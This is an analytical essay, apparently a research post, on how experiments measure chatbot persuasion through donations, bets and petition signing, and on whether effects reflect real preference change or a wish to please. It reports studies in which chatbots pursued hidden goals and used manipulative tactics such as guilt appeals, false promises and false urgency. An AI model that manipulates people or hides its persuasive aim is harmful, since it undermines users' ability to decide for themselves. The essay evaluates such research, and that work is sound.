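*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this objection. Its 2,254 participants played a dictator game, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. When researchers told participants the hypothesis, this changed their beliefs about the study's purpose but not their behaviour. However, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*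 combined 252 results from 52 psychology studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis, with wide variation. That effect is small, but many persuasion effects are no larger.

In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design normally prevents problems. They produced much of the evidence themselves, as de Quidt co-wrote the original study and Vesterlund and Wilson belong to the Pittsburgh team. Their verdict seems right for the experiments they have in mind. The usual precautions are to hide the hypothesis, put different people in each condition, and make decisions anonymous and paid. An influence evaluation can take most of these precautions, but it can hardly hide the hypothesis from someone a chatbot has just spent ten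 minutes trying to persuade.

A writer on a World Bank blog raised a different doubt about the original experiments. The sums were trivial, and participants never met the researchers or expected to deal with them again. But people who have received a large grant and several visits from programme staff may think their answers affect what they get next. Someone who has used the same AI assistant every day for a year resembles them at least in having had repeated contact.

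### Pleasing the chatbot instead

All these studies measure the wish to please a researcher. Ruth has dealt with two parties, though, and they may seem to want different things. The chatbot wants her to support the bog charity. The researcher may want that too, or may be hoping to see her resist. She may also want to stay consistent with what she has already said. If she typed "I'd definitely give something" during the conversation, refusing a few minutes later would make her feel insincere, whatever anyone else wanted. Her decision then looks more like this:

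v + d_R + d_C + k > c

where d_R is what pleasing the researcher is worth to her, d_C is what pleasing the chatbot is worth, and k is what she would pay to stay consistent. A hint from the researcher puts a limit on d_R only. Even if that turns out to be 2p, d_C could be 20p. Nor can an evaluator count on inattention to keep d_C small, because a participant who has been answering the chatbot for ten minutes has certainly noticed it.

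Deferring to the chatbot counts as compliance, and its effect belongs in d_C, only if Ruth goes along because saying no would feel rude or disappointing. If she follows the advice because she thinks the chatbot knows more about peat than she does, her beliefs have changed and the effect belongs in v.

In a demand treatment for the chatbot, the chatbot itself would make the request during the conversation. After the same exchange about bogs, it would tell some people that it would be pleased if they gave more than they otherwise would, and others that it would be pleased if they gave less, without adding any argument. A comparison group who had talked with it about recipes would get the same two requests. Suppose people in the bog conversation then offer 52p after the request to give more and 41p after the request to give less, and people in the recipe conversation offer 16p and 10p. The effect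 of the bog conversation, excluding any wish to please the chatbot, lies between 25p (41p − 16p) and 42p (52p − 10p).

However, a request from the chatbot may change how people see the task. If it has praised the charity for ten minutes and then asks Ruth to give less, she may wonder whether something is wrong with the charity. Asking her after the request what she believes a donation achieves would show whether this had happened. A researcher could also leave out the request and vary the audience, as Kelman did with his questionnaires, by telling half the participants that the chatbot will see their decision and the rest that it will not. To limit k, the researcher could stop the chatbot from asking some participants what they intend to do.

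Consistency is worth testing separately because the reassuring results about it come from surveys. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports that an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking people the same question before and after a treatment does not bias the estimated effect. But ticking a box on a form is a weaker commitment than typing a promise to an AI that replies with thanks.

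Several experiments from 2026 contain parts of such a treatment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI unsurprisingly made no difference, since almost everyone already knew. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, support rose by only 6.3 points.

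If people mainly wanted to please the chatbot, learning its aim should have made them agree more. They agreed less, which counts against politeness as the main reason for the original 12.6 points. However, the disclosure may also have changed their beliefs, because the disclosed instructions told the chatbot to conceal its aim, which gave participants good reason to trust its facts less. The experiment also had no version in which the chatbot aimed to reduce support, and participants gave up nothing by expressing the attitudes it measured.

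The brackets work because most people oblige a researcher and only about 5% defy one. If people tend to defy a chatbot, its request for higher offers could produce lower offers than its request for lower ones, and the upper and lower limits would swap. De Quidt and colleagues could correct for defiers because they observed the same people choosing with and without a hint. A chatbot study would probably need to do the same.

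People do not always resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. About 61% of participants picked a sponsored product without a warning or labels, compared with 55.5% when they were warned and the products were labelled as sponsored, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shoppers may not mind that a sales assistant wants a sale, or may have assumed it from the start.

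*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the simplest template for a treatment delivered by a chatbot. Participants discussed a decision with one of two chatbots before making it. The chatbots differed only in their system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model. One prompt included an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This encourages people in whatever direction they already favour, so it cannot bound the effect of pleasing the chatbot. To create a bracket, researchers would need to replace that instruction with two versions, one telling the chatbot to express a wish for more and the other a wish for less.

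*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also provides some indirect evidence on whether people go along with chatbots because they like them. Its 53 participants rated the chatbots that shifted their moral judgements about as likeable and as convincing as the control chatbots. Greater likeability therefore does not seem to explain the shift, although a sample that small could miss a modest difference, and people can be polite to a chatbot they do not especially like.

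The sponsored-product experiment comes closer to a costly test because it let participants choose between keeping the product they had picked and taking cash. Anyone who had picked a product only to satisfy the chatbot could easily have taken the cash, yet people whom the chatbot had persuaded valued their picks at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. This is hard to explain by politeness alone and easier to explain by a desire to be consistent, since participants who took the cash would have been admitting, a few minutes after picking the product, that they had not much wanted it.

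## Giving up a bonus: Google DeepMind's manipulation study

A researcher can promise people a bonus and then ask whether they will give some of it up, instead of offering them a choice between a product and cash. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know how well the company's model Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, meaning influence them by getting around their ability to reason.

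They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants first gave their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

- **Explicit steering:** participants talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
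- **Non-explicit steering:** the chatbot also had a hidden goal, but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Cards:** participants read information cards and did not use a chatbot.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions about whether to act on it, one of which involved money.

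The cards were one-sided too. Someone in the cards group might read six arguments against police use of facial recognition and none for it. Because every group received some persuasion, the experiments can show how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided cards do, but not what people would have done without any persuasion.

### Three uses for a bonus

In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and then donate from a guaranteed bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180, in steps of 10%, to a non-profit that campaigned on the issue. Studies that let people give up a bonus usually work this way. In an older example, *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017), 1,800 American online workers could donate some or all of a 50-cent fee to one of two real charities.

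The smallest donation was 30p or 30 cents, which should deter most people who only want to be polite to the researcher, judging by what de Quidt and colleagues found. The chatbot also had not asked for money, because its goal concerned the policy, not the charity.

The number of people who give also depends on how they are asked. In *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win*, Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018) asked 1,363 people to donate from small lottery winnings. People were 23% more likely to commit if asked before they knew whether they had won. The share of people who donated in Akbulut and colleagues' study is therefore a poor measure of how much they cared about the policy. Comparisons between the groups are not undermined, because every group was asked in the same way.

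In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. After the conversation or the cards, they divided it again, and the researchers locked this second plan. Participants then received an extra £1, $1 or ₹60, which they could keep or stake on their plan. They read that the researchers would run the plan through historical market data. The stake would double if the plan grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise be returned unchanged.

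In the health experiments, participants chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. The first 20% of the bonus bought three days' supply, and each further 20% bought one more day, up to seven. The fourth day therefore cost three times as much as each of the first three, so someone who stopped at three days may have liked the supplement a lot but found the fourth day too expensive.

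### How many people committed money

Akbulut and colleagues published the number of people in each group who put up any money at all.

| Money decision | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated (policy) | 175 of 1,193 (14.7%) | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) |
| Staked the extra bonus (finance) | 713 of 1,144 (62.3%) | 686 of 1,145 (59.9%) | 531 of 1,020 (52.1%) |
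| Paid for a trial (health) | 117 of 1,059 (11.0%) | 107 of 1,079 (9.9%) | 102 of 1,051 (9.7%) |

Only the finance differences were statistically significant. In finance, the share of people who staked their bonus was 10.3 percentage points higher with explicit steering than with cards (95% confidence interval about 6 to 14). The difference was 2.6 points in policy (just below zero to 5.3) and 1.3 points in health (−1.3 to 3.9).

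The policy result is too uncertain to count as evidence that chatbots do not affect donations. The data do not rule out an increase of five points, which would be large on a base of 12. When the two chatbot groups are combined, their difference from the cards group has a p-value of about 0.03. That would normally count as significant, but it is not adjusted for the many other comparisons in the study, and combining the groups after seeing that their results are nearly identical favors finding a difference. Reliably detecting an effect of two or three points would take larger groups.

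These figures also don't show how much people gave. Participants chose an exact amount, but someone who donated 30p counts the same as someone who donated £3.

International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* (2026) described the outcome as a change in "spending decisions, especially in finance". This loosely describes the finance task, in which participants decided whether to bet a bonus they had just received, not whether to spend money.

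### Switching funds and staking money

The chatbots had a much larger effect on which fund people preferred. Among participants who started with most of their imaginary money in the fund the researchers were arguing against, 65.1% switched after explicit steering and 35.2% after reading the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the number of people who took it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

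Staking the bonus: (713 ÷ 431) ÷ (531 ÷ 489) = 1.654 ÷ 1.086 = 1.52

Switching funds: (327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 1.869 ÷ 0.543 = 3.44

The share of people who switched was 1.85 times as high with the chatbot as with the cards, and the share who staked their bonus was 1.2 times as high. The odds ratio of 3.44 for switching is larger because it compares odds rather than shares.

The chatbot moved free answers by 30 points and paid ones by only 10, but these figures can't show that about two-thirds of the persuasion changed only what people said. They describe different people, since only those who began on the other side could switch, whereas everyone could stake a bonus. Switching was also fairly easy, because moving from 49% in the recommended fund to 51% counted as a switch, even though moving from 5% to 45% did not.

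More importantly, participants staked money on their own plan, whatever it was. Suppose a chatbot permanently convinced everyone it spoke to that the steady fund was better, while everyone who read the cards went on preferring the risky one. If both groups were equally confident in their plans, the same share of each would stake the bonus, and the money measure would show no effect even though the chatbot had changed which fund people preferred.

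### Which side got the money

The same problem affects the donations, and Akbulut and colleagues contradict themselves about how these worked. They first say that the charity always matched the participant's final view, so someone who ended up opposed to facial recognition could donate to a group that campaigned against it, whichever side the chatbot had taken. But when they describe their analysis, they define the outcome as a donation to an organisation aligned with the chatbot's goal.

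The appendix lists one charity for each side of every policy, which fits the description of the procedure. But it labels the outcome only as "Donation", and its totals include every participant, as they would under either description. It does not show how the team classified a donation to the side the chatbot had argued against.

If every donation counted, the result shows how strongly people were committed to their final view, not whether the chatbot had changed it. Suppose Ruth dislikes facial recognition, argues for ten minutes with a chatbot that defends it, and comes away angrier than before. She gives £1.20 to the campaign against it, and the researchers count her among the donors in the chatbot group. Another participant begins as a firm opponent who would gladly have given to that campaign. The chatbot turns him into a lukewarm supporter, and he gives to neither side. Counting donations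 would make the chatbot look more persuasive with Ruth than with him, when it only persuaded him.

If only donations to the chatbot's side counted, the result does give some evidence about direction, but it combines changes in which side people were on with changes in how ready they were to give. In the explicit steering group, 660 people began neutral or already on the chatbot's side, and 263 others switched to it. If nobody left, 77% of the group finished on that side. The same calculation gives 69% for the cards group. Even if nobody had become readier to give, this difference would raise the donation rate from 12.1% to about 13.6%, which is more than half of the observed increase.

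The procedure seems the better guide to what happened, and it is consistent with the other two topics. In finance, people staked money on their own plan, and in health, they paid for the supplement they ended up preferring. It seems safest to treat all three as measures of commitment to a final choice.

Donations are an imperfect measure even of commitment. Participants in India were the most likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, but less likely than other participants to have strengthened their views. These figures combine the chatbot and cards groups, so they don't show whether the chatbot worked better in India. But they suggest that donations depend partly on people's giving habits, or on how much the bonus is worth to them, and not only on how strongly they hold a view.

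The petition offers some indirect evidence. About 40% of people signed after explicit steering, compared with 34% after reading the cards, a significant difference. Both groups made 36 donations for every 100 signatures, whereas the chatbot group should have made fewer if the extra people had signed only because it was free. But there were too few donors to conclude much from this, and the published counts do not show how many people both signed and donated.

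### A stake is a bet

The finance result is the only clear effect on money, so it matters what staking a bonus involves. Unlike a donor, someone who stakes £1 has not given it up, because they may get it back or double it. For a person indifferent to risk, the average gain in pence is

100p − 50q

where p is the probability that the plan grows by more than 5% and q is the probability that it falls by more than 5%.

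Suppose Ruth has put everything in the risky fund and thinks it has a 30% chance of growing by that much and a 70% chance of falling by that much. Staking £1 would lose her 5p on average (30p − 35p), so she keeps it. After a conversation about robotics and space exploration, she thinks the chances are 60% and 40%. Staking £1 would now gain her 40p on average (60p − 20p), so she stakes it. Only her beliefs about the fund have changed, and she wants money as much as before.

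The funds' descriptions made staking look attractive. In the British and American versions, the steady fund gained about 8% in a good year and lost about 2% in a bad one. Anyone who believed the description and put everything in that fund could double the stake in a good year and would get it back in a bad one. The risky fund gained or lost 25% or more. If good and bad years are equally likely, a £1 stake gains an average of 50p on the steady fund and 25p on the risky one.

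Nearly half of the people who read the cards still kept their bonus. Some may have disliked any risk or doubted that the researchers would pay. Others may not have understood the arithmetic, despite a short quiz on the payouts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with the chatbot helped people engage with the technical details, which could explain why the finance results were stronger. If so, some of the extra people who staked their bonus did so because they understood that the offer was good, and their choice is not good evidence of harm.

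The decision that involved no money supports this interpretation. After locking their plan, participants could ask to discuss it with a professional adviser. After explicit steering, 19.7% did so, compared with 17.0% after the cards, a difference that was not significant. If people had staked their bonus out of politeness or a general wish to look committed, one would expect at least as large an effect on a request that cost no money. However, an appointment would still take up some of their time.

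### Charities and supplements that did not exist

Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, the funds and the supplements. They did not let participants leave the browser window during the study, to stop them from looking these up. They did not run any money through historical market data, and they explained this in a debriefing at the end.

There are good reasons to use invented charities and supplements. Participants have no existing loyalty to an invented charity, and the researchers can give each side of a debate a charity with a similar description. A real supplement might also harm someone, and a real campaign group would receive money because a chatbot had manipulated its donors.

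But an invented charity makes it harder to separate wants from beliefs. Participants knew it only from a sentence or two about its mission, with no figures on what a donation would achieve, so they had to guess, and a conversation could easily have changed their guess. If Ruth gives more after talking with the chatbot, she may care more about privacy, or she may just expect a campaign group to achieve more with £1.20 than she did before.

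Participants also had to believe that the charity existed. For anyone who doubted it, the question was hypothetical, so the task was no longer incentive-compatible. This would do little damage if doubt were equally common in every group, but a chatbot can change how trustworthy the whole study seems. In the health experiments, participants believed they were testing an AI health platform. They rated its chatbot about 3 out of 5 on average for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in the policy experiments. People who found the chatbot unhelpful may have been reluctant to buy supplements through the same platform, however much they wanted to sleep better.

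An invented charity can also be used only once, because participants learn in the debriefing that it does not exist. A researcher cannot repeat the offer a month later to see whether they still want to give. Some later experiments avoided this problem by using real causes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested donations of real money, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petitions and the organisations behind them.

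Akbulut and colleagues also didn't make any of these offers before the conversation, although they measured opinions both before and after it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable on average, so the finance difference is a real effect of the chatbot. But we can't tell whose willingness to pay changed. Someone who donated may have wanted to for years and only now had the chance, which would be mobilisation. People can't say beforehand what a charity is worth to them if they have never heard of it, but the researchers could have offered a different charity with a similar mission at the start, as Schleef and the song researchers did when they took their baselines on different items.

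### Tactics and outcomes

Besides measuring outcomes, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the chatbot used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it does not respect their ability to decide for themselves. Counting tactics also has a practical advantage. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they can only measure mild substitutes for the outcomes people fear, but they can examine a chatbot's tactics before its release without harming anyone.

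In the policy experiments, manipulative tactics did not reliably predict changes in behaviour. The chatbot used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the share of people who donated was almost identical, at 14.7% and 14.6% respectively. If the tactics did reliably predict changes in behaviour, counting them might eventually replace some experiments on people.

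Tactics did make a difference in the health experiments, where 55% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched after explicit steering and 41% after non-explicit steering. With the cards, 46% switched, which is more than with the non-explicit chatbot, although that difference could be due to chance. These cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, and they were more persuasive than the cards in the other experiments. Their persuasiveness may therefore explain the weak health results as much as any weakness in the chatbot does.

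Within the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their views if the chatbot had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources of information around them. None of the tactics was significantly associated with signing the petition or donating. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the associations may not be causal. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting. Another language model counted the tactics, with 95% accuracy on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so the totals are approximate.

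Measuring tactics as well as outcomes is sensible, because a donation can't show how someone was persuaded. Ruth might give the same £1.20 whether the chatbot told her something true and important about facial recognition or made her feel guilty. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

The researchers acknowledge that an online experiment is far from real life and involves no real harm. They tested only text conversations between one person and one chatbot, and did not test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They leave other settings, including companionship, romance and mental health, for future work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the results, Helen King likewise warned that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily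 predict behaviour outside it.

The company had already used a smaller version of the test to help decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), that version had 610 British participants and measured behaviour by whether they would donate to "a relevant cause" or sign a petition. King wrote that the team was exploring how to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. People with such beliefs are more likely to already support a real charity, and to notice if the one on the screen is unfamiliar.

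## Petitions and donations: when actions and attitudes move separately

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and three colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked people to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments, and some people took part in both. Each experiment used eight petitions. One, from Compassion in World Farming, was about the suffering of mother pigs, and another, from the Woodland Trust, urged governments to protect trees.

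The team gave each participant one randomly chosen petition. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then had the same opportunity to sign. These experiments, unlike Google DeepMind's, can therefore show what people would have done without any persuasion.

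### What each act cost

To sign, participants had to say they were willing, go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Signing cost no money, but participants had to spend a little time, give up some privacy and accept more email.

The first experiment included three other acts. Participants received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, chosen at random, and could donate any part of it, so each penny they gave came out of their own pay. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times to earn 3p per click for the organisation, which took effort but no money. Finally, they could leave the money with the petition's sponsor or redirect it to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The money was going to a good cause either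 way, so this choice cost them nothing. In the second experiment, participants instead directed 25p of the researchers' money to the sponsor, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Act | What it cost the participant | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | time, privacy, future emails | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
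| Donating from the bonus | money | +4.9% of the bonus (8p) | not offered |
| Clicking for the organisation | effort | +2.3 clicks | not offered |
| Keeping money with the sponsor | nothing | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |

The effects on signing are large, matching or exceeding those in many other randomised petition experiments the team reviewed, including some with face-to-face canvassing. But the participants were paid to talk with a chatbot. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is the harder part of persuasion, and the researchers acknowledge the same limit.

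The effect on donations is much smaller, and a wish to please could account for all of it. When de Quidt and colleagues had participants divide a dollar, simply asking them for a favour had an effect about three times as large. But the chatbot was instructed to get a signature, so participants were under less direct pressure to give money.

The size of the bonus is also some evidence of why people gave more. People with a bonus of £2 or £4 gave 12p more than the comparison group. If the four bonus groups were equal in size, people with 50p or £1 must have given about 4p more. Someone who only wants a little approval has no obvious reason to pay three times as much for it because their bonus is larger. However, people often think of a donation as a share of what they have, and may do so even when they give out of politeness.

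An extra 2.3 clicks raised about 7p per person, but the clicking result is fragile. Much of the effect came from a single petition on child poverty, and when the researchers left that petition out, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

### Money that could go elsewhere

Some people donate because refusing is unpleasant, and they may behave differently if they can avoid being asked. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 homes near Chicago. Some households found a flyer on the door the day before, with the hour of the visit and a box to tick if they did not want the fundraiser to visit. The flyer with this box reduced giving by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost donations were under $10. People who wanted to give but disliked visitors might have given by post or online instead, but hardly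 anyone did.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that saying no at the door felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the fundraiser was collecting for a local children's hospital, and $1.44 when the charity was an unfamiliar one from another state. In the earlier key-pressing experiments, the wish to please an unseen researcher was worth about 4 cents for ten minutes' work. The social pressure someone feels after seven minutes of a chatbot's attention could fall anywhere between these two cases.

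Participants could also redirect the money to GiveWell, which let them remain generous while dropping the cause. If the chatbot had only made participants want to give or look kind, they could have satisfied that wish just as well by choosing GiveWell. The extra people who kept the money with the sponsor must therefore have had some reason to favour it in particular.

That reason may not have been a new preference. Participants had heard a lot about the sponsor's cause and perhaps nothing about GiveWell, so they may have had different beliefs about what each would achieve. Some may have felt that switching would let the chatbot down. In the first experiment, participants also had to switch the money away from the sponsor, whereas in the second they picked from three options. People tend to leave things as they are, which may partly explain why the effect was larger in the first experiment,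 but the prompts and some of the petitions and models also differed.

### A correlation between chatbots

Participants also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, the chatbots raised support by 0.15 standard deviations.

To check this, the researchers calculated how much each version of the chatbot affected support and how much it affected signing. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The second had eight, each with its own persuasion strategy. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was significantly different from zero.

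With so few versions, the correlations are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and one of 0.18 across eight versions has an interval of roughly −0.60 to 0.79. Neither experiment rules out a fairly strong positive relationship. The researchers' statement that they observed no evidence of a correlation is therefore safer than their statement elsewhere that the effects "are uncorrelated".

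Random error in the effects also pulls such a correlation towards zero. Each version in the first experiment talked with about 430 people, so chance would typically shift its signing rate by about 2 percentage points. If the versions truly differed by no more than that, their ranking on signing would be mostly noise. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the differences in signing there are unlikely to be due to chance.

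A strong relationship can still be detected with a small number of versions. How much participants said they had learned from a version correlated with its effect on support at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The link between opinions and signing was clearly weaker, at least in the first experiment.

These are correlations between chatbots, not between people. Suppose three chatbots each talk with 100 people and get 20 of them to sign. With every chatbot, the signers' support rises by 2 points. Support among the other 80 people doesn't change with the first chatbot, but rises by half a point with the second and a full point with the third. Average support then rises by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 points, while signing stays at 20%. Opinion change looks unrelated to signing when we compare the chatbots, even though the people who signed changed their minds the most.

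The result therefore matters most to someone choosing between chatbots. An evaluator who finds that one model shifts attitudes more than another cannot assume that it will also get more people to act. The result does not show whether a person who changes their mind about a petition will then sign it.

Older research on persuasion gives more reason to trust attitudes as a guide to behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition researchers cite the same article to support their point that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond. The two findings may be compatible. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe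 and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies and found that choices such as whether to tell a story usually have small effects, and two small effects will often be similar whether or not one predicts the other.

### Dividing a bonus among charities

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested written appeals rather than conversations with a chatbot. In two experiments, they showed 1,300 Americans six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts, and people wrote the other three. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were members of the public competing for $10 prizes. Participants did not know who had written each post. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the six charities.

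The average AI-written post attracted 14.2% of the ten-cent bonus in the first experiment, compared with 12.7% for a human-written one. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The differences are statistically significant but amount to less than a third of a cent per post. Participants gave away more than 70% of the bonus in both experiments, which is not very surprising given how small it was.

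This design guards well against compliance. Generous people can give to any of the six charities, so generosity alone would not lead them to favour the AI's posts. Participants have no conversation partner to disappoint and cannot tell from the page which post the researchers hope will win. But every participant read appeals before dividing the money, so the experiments cannot show whether the posts made anyone more generous. A post may also have attracted money by changing what readers believed about a charity.

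Caffier and colleagues also asked participants how persuasive they found each post. Ratings and donations had correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 across individual posts and readers, and the AI's posts did better on both measures. Some of this correlation comes from the questionnaire, because one of its three statements was that the post "makes me want to donate". People who have just given a charity four cents will probably agree with that statement.

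Donations sometimes changed without a clear change in ratings. In the second experiment, some posts appealed to readers of a particular age, gender, political leaning and level of religiosity. Posts that matched the reader attracted 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Yet readers rated the matched and generic AI posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and the difference in ratings for human posts was not significant.

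In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the reverse, a large difference in ratings but no detectable difference in donations. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT had no instructions to argue for giving more or less. Participants rated its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than other people's. But they planned to donate an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

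The difference between ChatGPT and no advice has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −£10 to +£1. Talking with a chatbot therefore does not seem to make people more generous in itself, which suggests that the instructions to persuade mattered in the petition experiments. Convincing advice might also change so little because ChatGPT endorsed what the participant was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, and people can find advice very convincing when they already agree with it.

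### Facts, promises and plans

Earlier studies had found that chatbots change political opinions mainly by supplying facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three such experiments with 76,977 participants. The petition researchers found the same for opinions but not for signing. In their first experiment, chatbots told to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other, randomly chosen instructions. But they raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In both of the petition experiments, the chatbots people said they had learned most from were no better at collecting signatures.

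The second experiment used eight strategies from research on persuasion. Their effects on signing appear below, along with the part of the earlier model that each strategy seems most likely to change: the value of the cause (v), the wish to stay consistent (k) or the cost of signing (c). For four of the strategies, the published figures give only a range.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Likely to change | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
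|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the issue | give facts, evidence and expert findings | v, through beliefs | 16.2 |
| Information about impact | show what one person's action achieves | v, through beliefs | 16.2–20.6 |
| Emotional activation | arouse empathy and outrage | v, through what is salient | 16.2–20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | have people imagine regretting inaction | v or k | 16.2–20.6 |
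| Identity labelling | describe the person as someone who acts on their values | k | 16.2–20.6 |
| Commitment escalation | obtain small promises, then larger ones | k | 20.6 |
| Implementation intentions | help people plan when, where and how to act | c | 21.2 |
| All of these combined | choose freely among them | any | 23.7 |

Several of these strategies aim at compliance. Commitment escalation comes from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. The researchers describe its purpose as a conversation in which "compliance is framed as the self-consistent response". Someone who has told a chatbot that they care about trees, then that they would like to help, then that they will sign, may find it awkward to close the page. They can sign to avoid that awkwardness without wanting trees protected any more than they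 did at the start.

Implementation intentions can also get people to act without changing their preferences. A plan makes an action easier, which lowers c and can be enough for people who were already close to acting. This may explain why implementation intentions did slightly better than commitment escalation, although the 0.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Even the least successful strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with an average of 19.7, so most of the effect came from something the strategies shared. In every version, a chatbot talked with participants for several minutes and tried to get them to sign. The team did not test a chatbot that asked people to sign without giving reasons or encouragement. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 16 points came from persuasion and how many from a request that people found hard to refuse.

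### Supporters who had not yet acted

The team also divided participants by whether they had supported the petition beforehand, counting those who chose 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale as supporters. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who were not yet supporters, and changed actions mainly among those who were. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main results. The pattern fits an old distinction in political science between mobilising people who already hold a view and converting people who do not.

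Mobilising existing supporters can produce a large effect on its own. Suppose 50 of every 100 participants already support a petition, and 10 of those 50 sign it after a chat about recycling. If 30 of them sign after a chat about the petition instead, the signing rate rises by 20 percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

The comparison group also had the chance to sign, and more of its supporters declined, so the effect cannot come merely from showing supporters such a petition for the first time. The chatbot must have added something, but it could have raised signing just by making people want to please it or stay consistent, or by making signing easier. Signing a petition after a persuasive conversation takes real effort, but people can still do it because they have a new reason to oblige, without any change in their earlier preference.

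The same results can also be read another way, because a seven-point scale measures only coarsely whether people agree with a petition and doesn't measure how much they would give up for it. Suppose signing the Woodland Trust's petition costs everybody the equivalent of 10p in time and unwanted email. Ruth has rarely thought about trees, and the conversation raises the petition's value to her from nothing to 6p. She moves from 4 to 5 on the scale but does not sign. Her neighbour has supported the cause for years, and the conversation raises the petition's value to him from 8p to 12p. He chooses 6 both before and after the conversation, but he signs.

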